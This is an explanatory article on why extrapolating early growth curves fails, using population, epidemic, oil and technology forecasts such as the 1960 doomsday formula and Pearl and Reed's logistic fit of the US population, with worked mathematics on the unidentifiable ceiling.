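# Failed extrapolations from early growth curves in epidemics, resources and technology

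## Growth curves and what it means to extrapolate one

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ and calculated that the population would become infinite in late 2026. When the date arrived, the world held a little over 8 billion people. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the worry in many countries was now low birth rates.

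The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper itself gave a margin of five and a half years either way. But the three engineers used a fairly ordinary method, extrapolating a growth curve.

A growth curve is a series of measurements showing how a quantity rises over time, or a formula fitted to such a series. Extrapolating it means using the formula to estimate the quantity beyond the last measurement. Forecasters have done this with populations, epidemics, oil production, power stations and computer chips. They need only some past figures and the assumption that the pattern will continue, without a theory of why the quantity grows. The method has produced some very good forecasts and some very bad ones.

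### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

Exponential growth means growing by a constant percentage per unit of time. A town that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years and again in the next 23, so it adds more people each year although the percentage never changes. Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, estimated that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years. At that pace, Great Britain would have had 112 million people after a century. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015), the actual population in 1900 was 35 million.

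The population in the 1960 formula grows faster than exponentially. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population grows by a higher percentage and doubles sooner. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) traces the formula's doubling time from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which an exponential curve never does.

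In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst added a brake to Malthus's rule, so that growth slows as a population nears a limit. The result is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling is the level at which a growth curve finally flattens; mathematicians call it the upper asymptote and ecologists the carrying capacity. The inflection point is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. The formula is

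y(t) = L / (1 + a·exp(−kt))

where y(t) is the quantity at time t, and exp(−kt) is a number that equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as time passes. The other three letters are constants, and fitting the curve means choosing them:

- L is the ceiling. Once exp(−kt) has shrunk to almost nothing, the bottom of the fraction is almost 1 and y is almost L.
- k is the early growth rate. With k = 0.03 per year, the quantity at first grows by about 3 percent a year. A larger k also makes the whole S steeper.
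- a sets the starting position. At t = 0 the quantity is L/(1 + a), so a large a means that the curve starts far below its ceiling. Together with k it fixes the date of the inflection point, which falls at t = ln(a)/k, when the quantity has reached exactly half of L.

The best-known example is the logistic curve that the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted in 1920 to the United States censuses of 1790 to 1910. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) gives its constants as L = 197.27 million people, a = 67.32 and k = 0.0313 per year, with time measured from 1780. The curve starts at 2.9 million, grows at first by roughly 3 percent a year, and reaches half its ceiling, 98.6 million, in about 1914. The last census Pearl and Reed used, in 1910, counted 92 million people, so their data stopped just short of the inflection point.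 Data from that part of the curve give little information about where the ceiling lies.

Growth with a limit need not follow a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) lists several other formulas for S-shaped curves, including the Gompertz curve, which passes its inflection point at about 37 percent of the ceiling and so takes longer to level off than to get going. The logistic is popular partly because it has only three constants and is easy to fit.

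### Totals, rates and the bell curve

A cumulative total is everything counted so far, such as all the cases of a disease since the first one or all the oil a country has ever pumped. The slope of its curve is the current rate. If the total is 100,000 cases one January and 130,000 the next, the rate averaged 30,000 cases a year. The total cannot fall. When the rate drops, the total climbs more slowly, and when the rate reaches zero, the total has reached its maximum.

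For a logistic curve the slope has a particular shape. Differentiating the formula gives kL·a·exp(−kt) / (1 + a·exp(−kt))², and this is the same thing as

slope = k · y · (1 − y/L)

The first part, k · y, is exponential growth, in which the amount added is proportional to the amount already there. The bracket, which Verhulst added to slow growth, is the share of the ceiling still unfilled. Early on the bracket is close to 1, so the curve looks exponential. It falls toward 0 as the curve nears the ceiling, and growth almost stops. The slope is also small at the start, because there is little to grow from. At 10 percent of the ceiling the slope is 0.09kL, at 50 percent 0.25kL, and at 90 percent 0.09kL again.

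Plotted against time, those slopes make a bell curve, a symmetric rise and fall in a rate, with its peak at the inflection point of the S. On Pearl and Reed's curve the peak is a gain of about 1.5 million people a year. (A population is not strictly a cumulative total, since people die, but the arithmetic is the same with net growth as the rate.)

An epidemiologist who fits a bell curve to new cases per year also sets a ceiling on total cases, equal to the area under the curve. Conversely, a geologist who assumes a fixed total of recoverable oil limits how high the bell curve of yearly production can rise and how long it can last. The normal distribution is a slightly different bell curve from the logistic one, but its running total is also S-shaped.

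### Fit and forecast error

Fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to choose it. The standard fitting method is least squares, which means choosing the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. Forecast error is the gap between a prediction and a later observation that was not used for fitting. Forecasters can report the fit as soon as they draw the curve, but to measure forecast error they must either wait for new observations or test the curve on data they held back from the fitting.

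A curve that fits past data better can still forecast worse. By 1940 Pearl and colleagues had a second curve for the United States, fitted to all 16 censuses from 1790 to 1940, with a ceiling of 184 million. Its typical error over those censuses was 0.88 million people, compared with 1.37 million for the 1920 curve, as expected for a curve fitted to all 16 counts. They declined to say which curve would do better in 1950. The new one gave 143.8 million for that year and the old one 148.7 million. The census figure in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* is 151 million, so the new curve missed by about 7 million and the old one by under 3 million. This is only one pair of curves, and the older one may have done better only because its ceiling happened to be higher. Still, their fit to past censuses did not show which would forecast better. Sandberg and colleagues make the general point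 that describing a completed series is a different task from forecasting one whose missing data are always in the future.

Interpolation is estimating a value between two measurements. An estimate of the American population in 1855 cannot be far wrong, because there are counts from 1850 and 1860. Extrapolation is estimating a value beyond the measurements, with data on only one side. The time between the last data point and the date being forecast is called the horizon, and the error usually grows with it.

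The 1960 formula matched its 24 population estimates, which span nearly two thousand years, with a typical deviation of about 7 percent. But it gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and about 15 billion for 2015, when there were 7.3 billion. It also fails when run backwards. As Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out, it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, well before any estimate of the beginning of the universe.

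An extrapolation can fail because the formula was always wrong beyond the range of the data. It can also fail because the process that generates the data changes. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as *Doomsday* came out, and Shendruk puts today's birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. Cohen objected that the model left no room for people choosing to have fewer children. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a richer formula might have allowed for the change.

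Careful forecasters publish a range along with their central figure, and anyone can later check that range against the outcome. A 95 percent prediction interval should contain the outcome about 19 times in 20. *Learning as We Go* (2020) checked the first COVID-19 forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington and found that the actual number of daily deaths fell outside the interval in 51 to 76 percent of American states.

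### Three kinds of wrong call

Some forecasters expect growth to stop too soon. Verhulst's first curve for Belgium had a ceiling of 6.6 million people. He distrusted it and tried another in which growth slowed more gradually. This curve also matched past data, but its ceiling was 9.4 million. Belgium had 11 million people by 2015, according to Nautilus. The United States passed Pearl and Reed's ceiling in the 1960s and had 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported by The Washington Times (2026). Part of this error comes from curve-fitting software. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, warns that these programs tend to flatten an S-curve as early and as low as their settings allow.

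Others project growth for too long. The 1960 formula did this for the world's population, as did planners who extrapolated the early growth of nuclear power or aircraft speed. People have made both errors about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Some announced its end too early, and others expected it to last longer than it did.

A third mistake is to predict a decline that does not come. In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir fitted a bell curve to six yearly counts of new AIDS cases in the United States and concluded that cases would soon begin to fall. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) covered the forecast and the objections to it. New diagnoses kept rising until 1992, according to *HIV surveillance* (2011). A bell curve for yearly cases also sets a ceiling on the total, and their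 ceiling was too low. Bregman and Langmuir expected about 200,000 cases in all, but CDC, the federal public health agency, had recorded 774,467 by the end of 2000.

Some forecasts have to be judged on more than one point. In April 2020, IHME (2020) suggested that daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States might already have peaked, and estimated 60,308 deaths by 4 August, with a range up to 140,381. IHME's own count on 6 August was 158,000 (IHME, 2020). Whether Hubbert's forecast of American oil production was right depends on the time horizon. He applied a bell curve to production in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956), and production did peak in 1970, inside the predicted window, and then declined (Deming, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, 2023). Decades later it rose again, reaching a record in 2025 (EIA, *United States on track for record crude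 oil production in 2026*, 2026).

Many people made forecasts about nuclear power, aircraft speed and Moore's law over several decades, and no single curve represents any of these cases. Each of the other cases has a dated forecast that can be compared with the outcome.

| Quantity | Years of data | Data points | Forecast | Outcome | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | AD 0–1958 | 24 | Infinite in 2026 (±5.5 years) | Over 8 billion in 2026 | Von Foerster and colleagues; Gibbs |
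| US population | 1790–1910 | 13 | Ceiling of 197.27 million | 341.8 million in 2025 | Pearl and colleagues; The Washington Times |
| New US AIDS cases per year | 1982–1987 | 6 | Peak of 21,978 in 1988 | Peak of 75,457 in 1992 | The Globe and Mail; *HIV surveillance* |
| Total US COVID-19 deaths | To April 2020 | Daily counts | 60,308 by 4 August 2020 | 158,000 by 6 August 2020 | IHME; IHME |
| US crude oil production | To 1956 | Yearly figures | Peak in 1965–1970 | Peak in 1970; record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025 | Deming; EIA |

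## Why early data do not reveal where growth will stop

Pearl and Reed's censuses ended just short of the inflection point, and the slope formula for the logistic curve shows why they contained so little information about the ceiling. With y′ for the slope, it reads

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

In the logistic equation dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L), the ceiling L appears only in the bracket, which is close to 1 early on whatever L is. When y is 1 percent of L, the bracket equals 0.99. If the ceiling were ten times higher, it would equal 0.999, so a tenfold increase in L changes the growth rate by less than 1 percent. Over a short early period, growth is therefore nearly exponential, and the approximation y(t) ≈ y(0)·exp(kt) does not contain L.

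*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an essay that preceded the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, explains that finding the limit L of a sigmoid (any S-shaped curve) from early data requires detecting a small drop in the growth rate, from just under k to slightly further under k. The forecaster has to distinguish two exponentials with almost the same exponent at the start of their range, where they have had the least time to separate.

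### A tenfold difference in the outcome

Suppose a population starts at 100 and k is 0.2 per day. The second and third columns of the table show its size under ceilings of 10,000 and 100,000. The last column gives the typical random error in a count, roughly the square root of the number counted.

| Day | Ceiling 10,000, k = 0.2 | Ceiling 100,000, k = 0.2 | Ceiling 10,000, k = 0.215, start 94 | Typical counting error |
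|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 10 |
| 5 | 267 | 271 | 271 | 16 |
| 10 | 695 | 734 | 753 | 27 |
| 15 | 1,687 | 1,971 | 1,927 | 44 |
| 30 | 8,030 | 28,766 | 8,572 | |
| 60 | 9,994 | 99,390 | 9,997 | |

On day 5, the counts under the two ceilings differ by 4, well within the counting error of 16. On day 10, the gap is about 40 and the error is 27, so a single count is still weak evidence for either ceiling. By day 15, the gap is 284, and a forecaster who knew that k was exactly 0.2 could tell the two ceilings apart.

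But forecasters do not know k, so they have to estimate it and the starting level from the same counts. The curve in the fourth column has the low ceiling, a slightly faster growth rate and a slightly lower start. Through day 15 it stays within about one counting error of the curve with the high ceiling, because the faster growth makes up for the earlier slowing. Two weeks of data therefore fit both curves about equally well, although one ends ten times higher than the other.

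In principle three exact measurements are enough, because the logistic formula has only three constants. If u₀, u₁ and u₂ stand for 1/y at three equally spaced times, then

1/L = (u₀u₂ − u₁²) / (u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

The top line of the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so small errors in the counts can greatly change the estimated ceiling. For the curve with a ceiling of 100,000, the counts 100, 271 and 734 give an estimate of about 520,000, and the only source of error is that the counts are rounded to whole numbers. Changing the middle count to 272 gives a ceiling of about 37,000. Changing it to 270 gives a negative result, which means that growth appears to be speeding up and has no ceiling.

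A quantity is unidentifiable when very different values of it fit the available data equally well. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a constant can be learned in principle and whether it can be learned in practice from the data at hand. When the data are early, the ceiling of a logistic curve can be learned in principle but not in practice. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that data from the early and middle part of a logistic curve do determine the ceiling, but only within an extremely wide range.

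Estimates of the ceiling can vary widely even when the data contain no added noise. Banks, Ernstberger and Grove (2006), in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals in Inverse Problems*, generated 13 points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80, as it climbed from 0.1 to about 0.5. They then had a computer search for the best-fitting constants from several starting guesses. Three of the searches ended at ceilings of 6.6, 53 and 126, each with a typical error of less than 0.001 at the 13 points. A perfect search would have found 80, but the fit hardly changes as the ceiling varies, so the program's result depended on its starting guess.

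### Slowing that leaves no early trace

So far we have assumed that growth slows as the bracketed term in Verhulst's equation describes, but a forecaster rarely has grounds for assuming that. In an epidemic, it means assuming that people meet at random. When half the population has caught the disease, half of the people an infected person meets have already had it, so each infected person passes it on at half the original rate. But real people have different numbers of friends, their friends know each other, and they change their behaviour during an epidemic.

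Sandberg and colleagues therefore replace the bracket with a general slowing term H(y):

y′ = k·H(y)·y

H equals 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic curve it falls in a straight line, so anyone who could measure the beginning of the line precisely could extend it to the end. Other shapes do not allow this. The clearest case in the paper is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

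which means the smaller of the two values in the bracket. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H is exactly 1 and growth is purely exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at L. A population of 2,000 that has so far grown exponentially could be heading for 4,000 or for 4 million, and every measurement up to now would be the same. Infinitely many perfect measurements would not help. The date of the inflection point is just as well hidden, since it comes at the moment when H starts to fall.

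Some real processes resemble that formula. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (Browning and Simpson, 2023) uses the Greenspan model of tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells grown in the laboratory. At first nutrients reach every cell and the ball's volume grows exponentially. Once the ball is too large for enough nutrient to reach the centre, the cells there stop dividing, and later they die. With the paper's settings, a ball that starts with a radius of 10 micrometres takes about seven and a half days to reach 120 micrometres, the radius at which the central cells stop dividing. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), Browning and Simpson simulated 22 measurements from the first five days, with errors of only 2 micrometres. They could recover the growth rate but not the maximum size, because nothing had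 yet begun to limit the ball's growth.

Early growth may also involve different people from later growth. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population with a small group A (10 percent) and a large group B (90 percent). In one version, 30 percent of A and 80 percent of B are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the other, only 10 percent of A and none of B are immune, but people in B take ten days to become infectious. The two case curves are indistinguishable for about 18 days, so a forecast based on them at that point would have been the same for both versions. The curves then diverge sharply, because at most 25 percent of the population can catch the disease in the first version, compared with 99 percent in the second.

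Sales of new technologies are hard to forecast for a similar reason. Marketing textbooks divide buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales come only from the first two groups, but the inflection point falls between the two majorities, and the ceiling depends on how many people eventually buy, including the laggards. If the early buyers behave differently from everyone else, their purchases can't be used to predict how many others will buy.

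### Growth rate first, ceiling later

Early data are not useless, since they usually give a good estimate of k. The sensitivity of a curve to one of its constants is the amount by which y changes when that constant changes slightly. For a logistic curve with a fixed starting level, differentiation gives

- sensitivity to L = (y/L)² · (1 − exp(−kt))
- sensitivity to k = t · y · (1 − y/L)

When y is at 10 percent of the ceiling L, adding 100 to L raises y by at most 1, so early measurements depend on the growth rate k and hardly at all on the ceiling. At half the ceiling, the same change raises y by up to 25, and near the top by almost 100. Changing k has almost no effect near the top, because the curve levels off at the same height however fast it got there. Sandberg and colleagues, citing earlier work by Daly and colleagues, say that after the inflection point the data become good for estimating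 L and poor for estimating k.

Banks, Dediu and Ernstberger (2007), in *Sensitivity Functions and Their Uses in Inverse Problems*, showed that early data can determine a curve's growth rate without determining its ceiling, while late data can do the reverse. Their example had a ceiling of 17.5 and a growth rate of 0.7. Four searches using the earliest part of the curve gave growth rates between 0.697 and 0.704, but ceilings between 10.7 and 34.2. Estimates from the flat part at the end were all within 0.02 of the true ceiling, but their growth rates ranged from 0.55 to 1.78. Data from the middle of the curve, which included the inflection point, gave both constants almost exactly.

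Taking more measurements early in the curve improves the estimate of its ceiling much less than waiting for later data. One test started with 50 noisy measurements spread over the whole curve and added 50 more. When all the new measurements came from the last stretch, where the curve had already reached about 96 percent of its ceiling, the standard error of the ceiling fell by 44 percent. When they came from anywhere earlier, it fell by 7 percent.

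### Why fitted curves tend to bend at the present

Early fits tend to err in the same way. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an outbreak person by person and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative total as new cases came in. The fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast and moved forward with it until the real one arrived at around day 20. Fitted ceilings likewise tend to be about twice the current level, because the inflection point of a logistic curve lies at half its ceiling.

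Pearl and Reed's curve, for example, put the inflection point about four years after their last census and the ceiling at 2.1 times the last count. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a more recent case, a curve that a Wharton team fitted in early 2026 to the evaluation group METR's measurements of AI capabilities. That curve put the bend at about the time of the analysis.

Early data do not reveal where growth will stop, partly because a distant ceiling has no visible effect on them. A program reports a finite ceiling because the percentage growth rate has already dropped, and in the logistic formula the rate drops only as y nears the ceiling L. If the rate has fallen to half of k, for example, L must be twice y. But chance errors in the last few measurements can also produce such a drop, as can many real processes unrelated to a ceiling.

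The percentage growth rate of an epidemic often falls from the beginning. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, fitted the early phase of 20 outbreaks with the formula y′ = r·yᵖ, where y is the cumulative number of cases. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls steadily as y rises, but y never levels off. Their estimates of p ranged from 0.14 for Ebola in one Liberian district to 0.98 for influenza in San Francisco in 1918, and averaged 0.61. They suggest that growth slows because diseases that need close contact spread through clusters of people who mostly know each other, and because people become more careful as cases mount.

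In an outbreak with p at that average, the percentage growth rate drops by about 60 percent as the total grows from 100 cases to 1,000. A logistic curve with the same drop between those two levels has a ceiling of about 1,600 cases and is already past its inflection point at 1,000, although the formula that generated the case counts has no ceiling.

A slowdown can also be a shift from fast to slower exponential growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, built an epidemic model in which part of the population goes into lockdown and some people leave it again. With one set of constants, taken from a fit to Spanish COVID-19 data, cases at first double in under two days. Growth then slows for weeks as the lockdown takes hold, until cases double about once a month. An observer could easily have expected a peak during the slowdown. When Castro and colleagues generated complete,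 error-free data from this model and fitted the growing phase, the possible futures still varied widely. In 3 percent of them the lockdown stopped the epidemic, which was impossible under the true constants.

Early fits tend to put the ceiling near the last observed value, but not always. In the 2006 experiment by Banks and colleagues, which used noise-free data, the three ceilings were between about 13 and 250 times the last value. An early fit can also put the ceiling too high. If growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling, as in Sandberg and colleagues' example, a logistic curve fitted to exact data below that point has no finite ceiling, even if growth is about to slow.

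### When the ceiling becomes easier to estimate

Predicting where growth will stop becomes much easier some time after the inflection point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reanalysed the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, cutting off the data at successive dates. The second wave reached its turning point on 24 May. With data to 25 May, the fitted curve levelled off at 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. With data to 29 May, the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first range. The method could detect each of the outbreak's three turning points only five to ten days after it happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reported a similar result for Zika in Brazil, where estimates of the final size converged once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

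Even when an outbreak has reached its peak, its final size often remains poorly determined, according to *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023), although the data available by then usually give a much better idea of the initial growth rate and of the timing and height of the peak. One reason is that the second half of an S-curve need not mirror the first. Sandberg and colleagues drew four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5. After that, growth slows at a different rate in each, and the ceilings range from 1 down to about 0.67. Even perfect data for the first half would not distinguish them. If there are good grounds for believing that the curve is symmetric, the second half can be inferred from the first.

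Knowing L from other evidence helps at any stage. The share of households that own a refrigerator cannot exceed 100 percent, for example, and if nearly all households seem likely to buy one eventually, a forecaster only has to estimate the timing. But such a limit is often only an upper bound on L. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and most infect far fewer. In the simplest epidemic models, immunity starts to push case numbers down once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. That share is a third if R₀ is 1.5 and two thirds if R₀ is 3. Estimates of R₀ are highly uncertain early in an epidemic of a new disease.

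*COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) is the source of a rule of thumb that a logistic forecast becomes reliable once the total has passed a third of its ceiling. The forecaster must know the ceiling to apply this rule. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a ceiling estimated from the same early fit may be far too low, in which case the total will seem to have passed a third of the true ceiling when it has not. They would consider the rule only where independent evidence fixes the ceiling, and even then a forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric.

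Knowing the growth rate should help too, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a curve from five noisy points before its inflection point, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But their method started by assuming that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the average of that range is also 1. Estimates that depend heavily on this assumption will be close to the true ceiling even if the data contribute little.

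### How a simple formula produces false certainty

A program that fits a logistic curve will nearly always return a value for the ceiling, L, often with a margin of error. That margin accounts for noise in the measurements, but it is calculated on the assumption that growth slows in the logistic way, which usually cannot be checked from early data. Sandberg and colleagues call the result spurious certainty, because choosing a formula with an identifiable ceiling does not supply information about the ceiling that the data lack.

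In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) simulated cells growing until they filled a dish. They used the slowing term H(y) = 1 − (y/L)², which slows growth later than the logistic term does, and then fitted an ordinary logistic curve to the results. The fits looked excellent and the margins of error for the growth rate were narrow, but they did not contain the true rate. The margins also shifted with the starting number of cells. Those for a dish that began one-tenth full did not overlap with those for a dish that began half full, so a biologist would have concluded that the dishes held different kinds of cells, even though the simulated cells were identical.

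This experiment estimated the growth rate from data that run all the way to the ceiling, which is an easier test than forecasting L from early data. Even so, the wrong formula distorted the estimate in a way that was not apparent from the quality of the fit. When Browning and colleagues instead allowed for many possible shapes of H, the estimated ranges did contain the true growth rate.

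## How a change of conditions broke the 1920 forecast of the United States population

Pearl and Reed's 1920 paper opens by warning that curve-fitting alone cannot demonstrate the law that makes a population grow. Shulman's *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (1997) includes long extracts from the paper. Their first aim was to estimate the United States population in the years between censuses, which take place only every ten years. Statisticians need these estimates to calculate birth and death rates, and a smooth curve through the censuses would supply them.

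They then looked for a law that would also hold in the future. They wrote that it would be "the height of presumption" to predict the population accurately a thousand years ahead, but that a real law should give a rough idea of it unless a "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances" came in between.

### Where the ceiling came from

Pearl and Reed started from the fact that the United States has a fixed area. They arrived at Verhulst's equation, without knowing his work, by assuming that growth depends on the current population and on the land's unused capacity to support more people. They argued that people in a thinly settled country see boundless opportunities, have large families and encourage friends abroad to join them, and that all these tendencies weaken as the land fills up.

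They also listed six conditions that any growth curve for a limited area must meet, the first of which was that it level off at some height. They therefore assumed a ceiling and estimated its height from the census counts alone, without a separate estimate of how many people the country could support, based for example on farmland or harvests.

The resulting curve, with its ceiling of 197.27 million, passes exactly through three of the 13 counts: 3.929 million in 1790, 23.192 million in 1850 and 91.972 million in 1910. Those three counts are enough to determine the ceiling, and choosing a different three changes it. The counts of 1810, 1860 and 1910 give a ceiling of 174 million, and those of 1830, 1870 and 1910 give 213 million. All three ceilings are far below the 331 million people the census counted in 2020.

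The choice of formula mattered far more. Pflaumer, in *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*, fitted the censuses of 1790 to 1910 with the Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that takes longer to level off than Pearl and Reed's. Its ceiling was 1.88 billion people, almost ten times theirs. The ceiling also changed greatly with the last census included, from 2.8 billion with data to 1900 to 416 million with data to 1940. Percentage growth was clearly slowing, but the censuses were not enough to determine whether the population would level off at 200 million or at 2 billion.

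Verhulst had run into the same difficulty with Belgium. In his 1845 paper he wrote that infinitely many hypotheses were possible about how growth slows, and that he had chosen the simplest. His two population ceilings for Belgium, both too low, differed only because he had changed that hypothesis. He considered the data of his day inadequate. According to Shulman's extracts, he had already abandoned the work when his former teacher, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet, invited him to publish the results in 1838. Verhulst used the American censuses of 1790 to 1840 as his example of unchecked growth, since the population was slightly more than doubling every 25 years on land that seemed almost unlimited.

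### Thirty years of good forecasts

Pearl and Reed did their calculations in 1919, so the 1920 census was a test of their forecast. Their curve gave 107.4 million, 1.6 percent above the census count of 105.7 million. For 1930 it gave 122.4 million, 0.3 percent below the count of 122.8 million, and for 1940 it gave 136.3 million, 3.7 percent above the count of 131.4 million. Pearl and colleagues thought that even the 1940 error was perhaps no larger than the error in the census count.

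A straight line through the counts of 1900 and 1910 would have done nearly as well as the curve, which a teaching page from the Mathematical Association of America credits with "remarkable predictive ability" over this period. The line has no ceiling and adds 16 million people every decade. It is 2.1 percent too high in 1920, 0.9 percent too high in 1930 and 6.5 percent too high in 1940.

The two forecasts agree because a logistic curve is almost straight near its inflection point, which Pearl and Reed's curve reached in about 1914. Their curve rises by 15.4, 15.0 and 13.9 million in the three decades from 1910 to 1940. The three censuses therefore tested whether the population would keep growing by roughly 15 million a decade. They provided very little evidence about whether it would stop at 197 million, because a population with a much higher limit, or none, could have produced similar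 counts.

Population totals also make a forecast look better than it is. Most of the people in any census were already alive at the previous one, so even a poor forecast of growth gives a total that is not far off. The increases are a harder test:

- In the 1920s the curve rose by 15.0 million and the population by 17.1 million.
- In the 1930s the curve rose by 13.9 million and the population by only 8.6 million.
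- In the 1940s the curve rose by 12.4 million and the population by about 19 million.

The 1920 curve's forecast of growth was 60 percent too high for the 1930s and about 35 percent too low for the 1940s. These errors largely cancelled out, so the curve came within 2 percent of the 1950 count. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was becoming accurate again when it was actually failing.

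### The lower ceiling of 1940

Pearl and his colleagues were unsure whether the low count of 1940 was a minor fluctuation that the next decade would offset or the start of a different trend. They had promised to calculate a new curve if conditions changed, and they now did so "as a token of good faith". Because the new data included the slow growth of the 1930s, the curve's ceiling fell from 197 to 184 million. The paper appeared on 22 November 1940, five days after Pearl's death.

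Some experts had already concluded that the ceiling should be much lower. In *Population Trends in Relation to Land Utilization*, O. E. Baker (1930) of the government's Bureau of Agricultural Economics reasoned from births rather than from a growth curve. Births had fallen from 24.3 per thousand people in 1921 to about 18.8 in 1929, and first-grade enrolment had been declining slowly since 1918. He concluded that the population would peak at about 160 million near 1960 and then shrink. He thought population easier to predict than any other economic or social fact, provided that the immigration laws stayed the same.

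He expected an increase of 9 or 10 million in the 1940s and only a few million in the 1950s. The actual increases were 19 million and 28 million. When the 1950 census results came out, Scientific American's *The Census* reported that growth had been much larger than expected.

The table compares both logistic curves, and the straight line through 1900 and 1910, with the counts in the State of Wyoming's *U.S. Decennial Census Population*. All figures are in millions. The counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which Pearl and Reed left out, but the two states make up less than 1 percent of the total.

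| Census | Count | 1920 curve | 1940 curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 155.9 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 171.9 |
| 1970 | 203.3 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 187.8 |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 203.8 |
| 1990 | 248.7 | 180.4 | 170.8 | 219.8 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 235.8 |
| 2010 | 308.7 | 187.9 | 176.8 | 251.7 |
| 2020 | 331.4 | 190.3 | 178.8 | 267.7 |

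By 2020 the 1920 curve was 43 percent too low and the 1940 curve 46 percent too low. Thirty more years of data had made the forecast worse, because growth was unusually slow in the last ten and the curve was fitted as if that slowdown meant the population was nearing its ceiling.

### Births, immigration and longer lives

The first change was a rise in births. In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, a paper given to the American Statistical Association in August 1960, Davis described the rise as wholly unexpected. More people married, and they married younger. The share of women aged 20 to 24 who were married rose from 51 percent in 1940 to 70 percent by 1959. Americans had 40.5 million babies between 1950 and 1959, and the population grew by 28 million in that decade, while the 1920 curve predicted growth of less than 11 million.

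The Census Bureau also underestimated the baby boom. In August 1950, with the boom already under way, it published three projections, and births over the next ten years exceeded the highest by 5 percent. Davis wrote that the 1920 curve had fitted fairly closely up to 1950 but that its future course was now "wholly unbelievable".

Immigration mattered more before and after the baby boom than during it. In the two decades before the First World War, it supplied about a third of American population growth, according to *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*. New laws cut immigration sharply in the 1920s, and in 1960 Davis still regarded it as a small part of growth. Congress loosened the restrictions in 1965. As birth rates fell after the boom, immigrants and their children kept the population growing.

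Americans also live longer than expected. Baker put life expectancy at 59 years in 1930 and wrote that 63 was "all that can be hoped for". Life expectancy passed 63 in the 1940s and is now in the high seventies. When people live longer, more generations are alive at once, so the same number of births supports a larger population.

In 1925 the British statistician George Udny Yule, who admired Pearl and Reed's work, offered a way to tell whether conditions had changed or the formula had been wrong all along. On a logistic curve the percentage growth rate falls from the start. If the rate rises steadily, Yule wrote, the population cannot be following a single logistic curve, but it may be passing from one to another, as when an agricultural country begins to industrialise. American growth rose from 7 percent in the 1930s to 14.5 percent in the 1940s and 18.5 percent in the 1950s. By Yule's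 test, the population was no longer following the original curve by 1960, when it was still 18 million below the forecast maximum.

This is good evidence of a change of conditions, meaning a shift in the process that generates the data, after which the old curve no longer applies. But the forecast probably also rested on a misinterpretation of the earlier data. In a logistic curve, growth slows only because the population is approaching its ceiling. American women had been having fewer children since at least 1800, when the country still had vast amounts of unfarmed land. If much of the slowdown before 1910 came from smaller families, and families were shrinking for reasons other than a shortage of land, then the slowdown was little evidence of how many people the land could hold.

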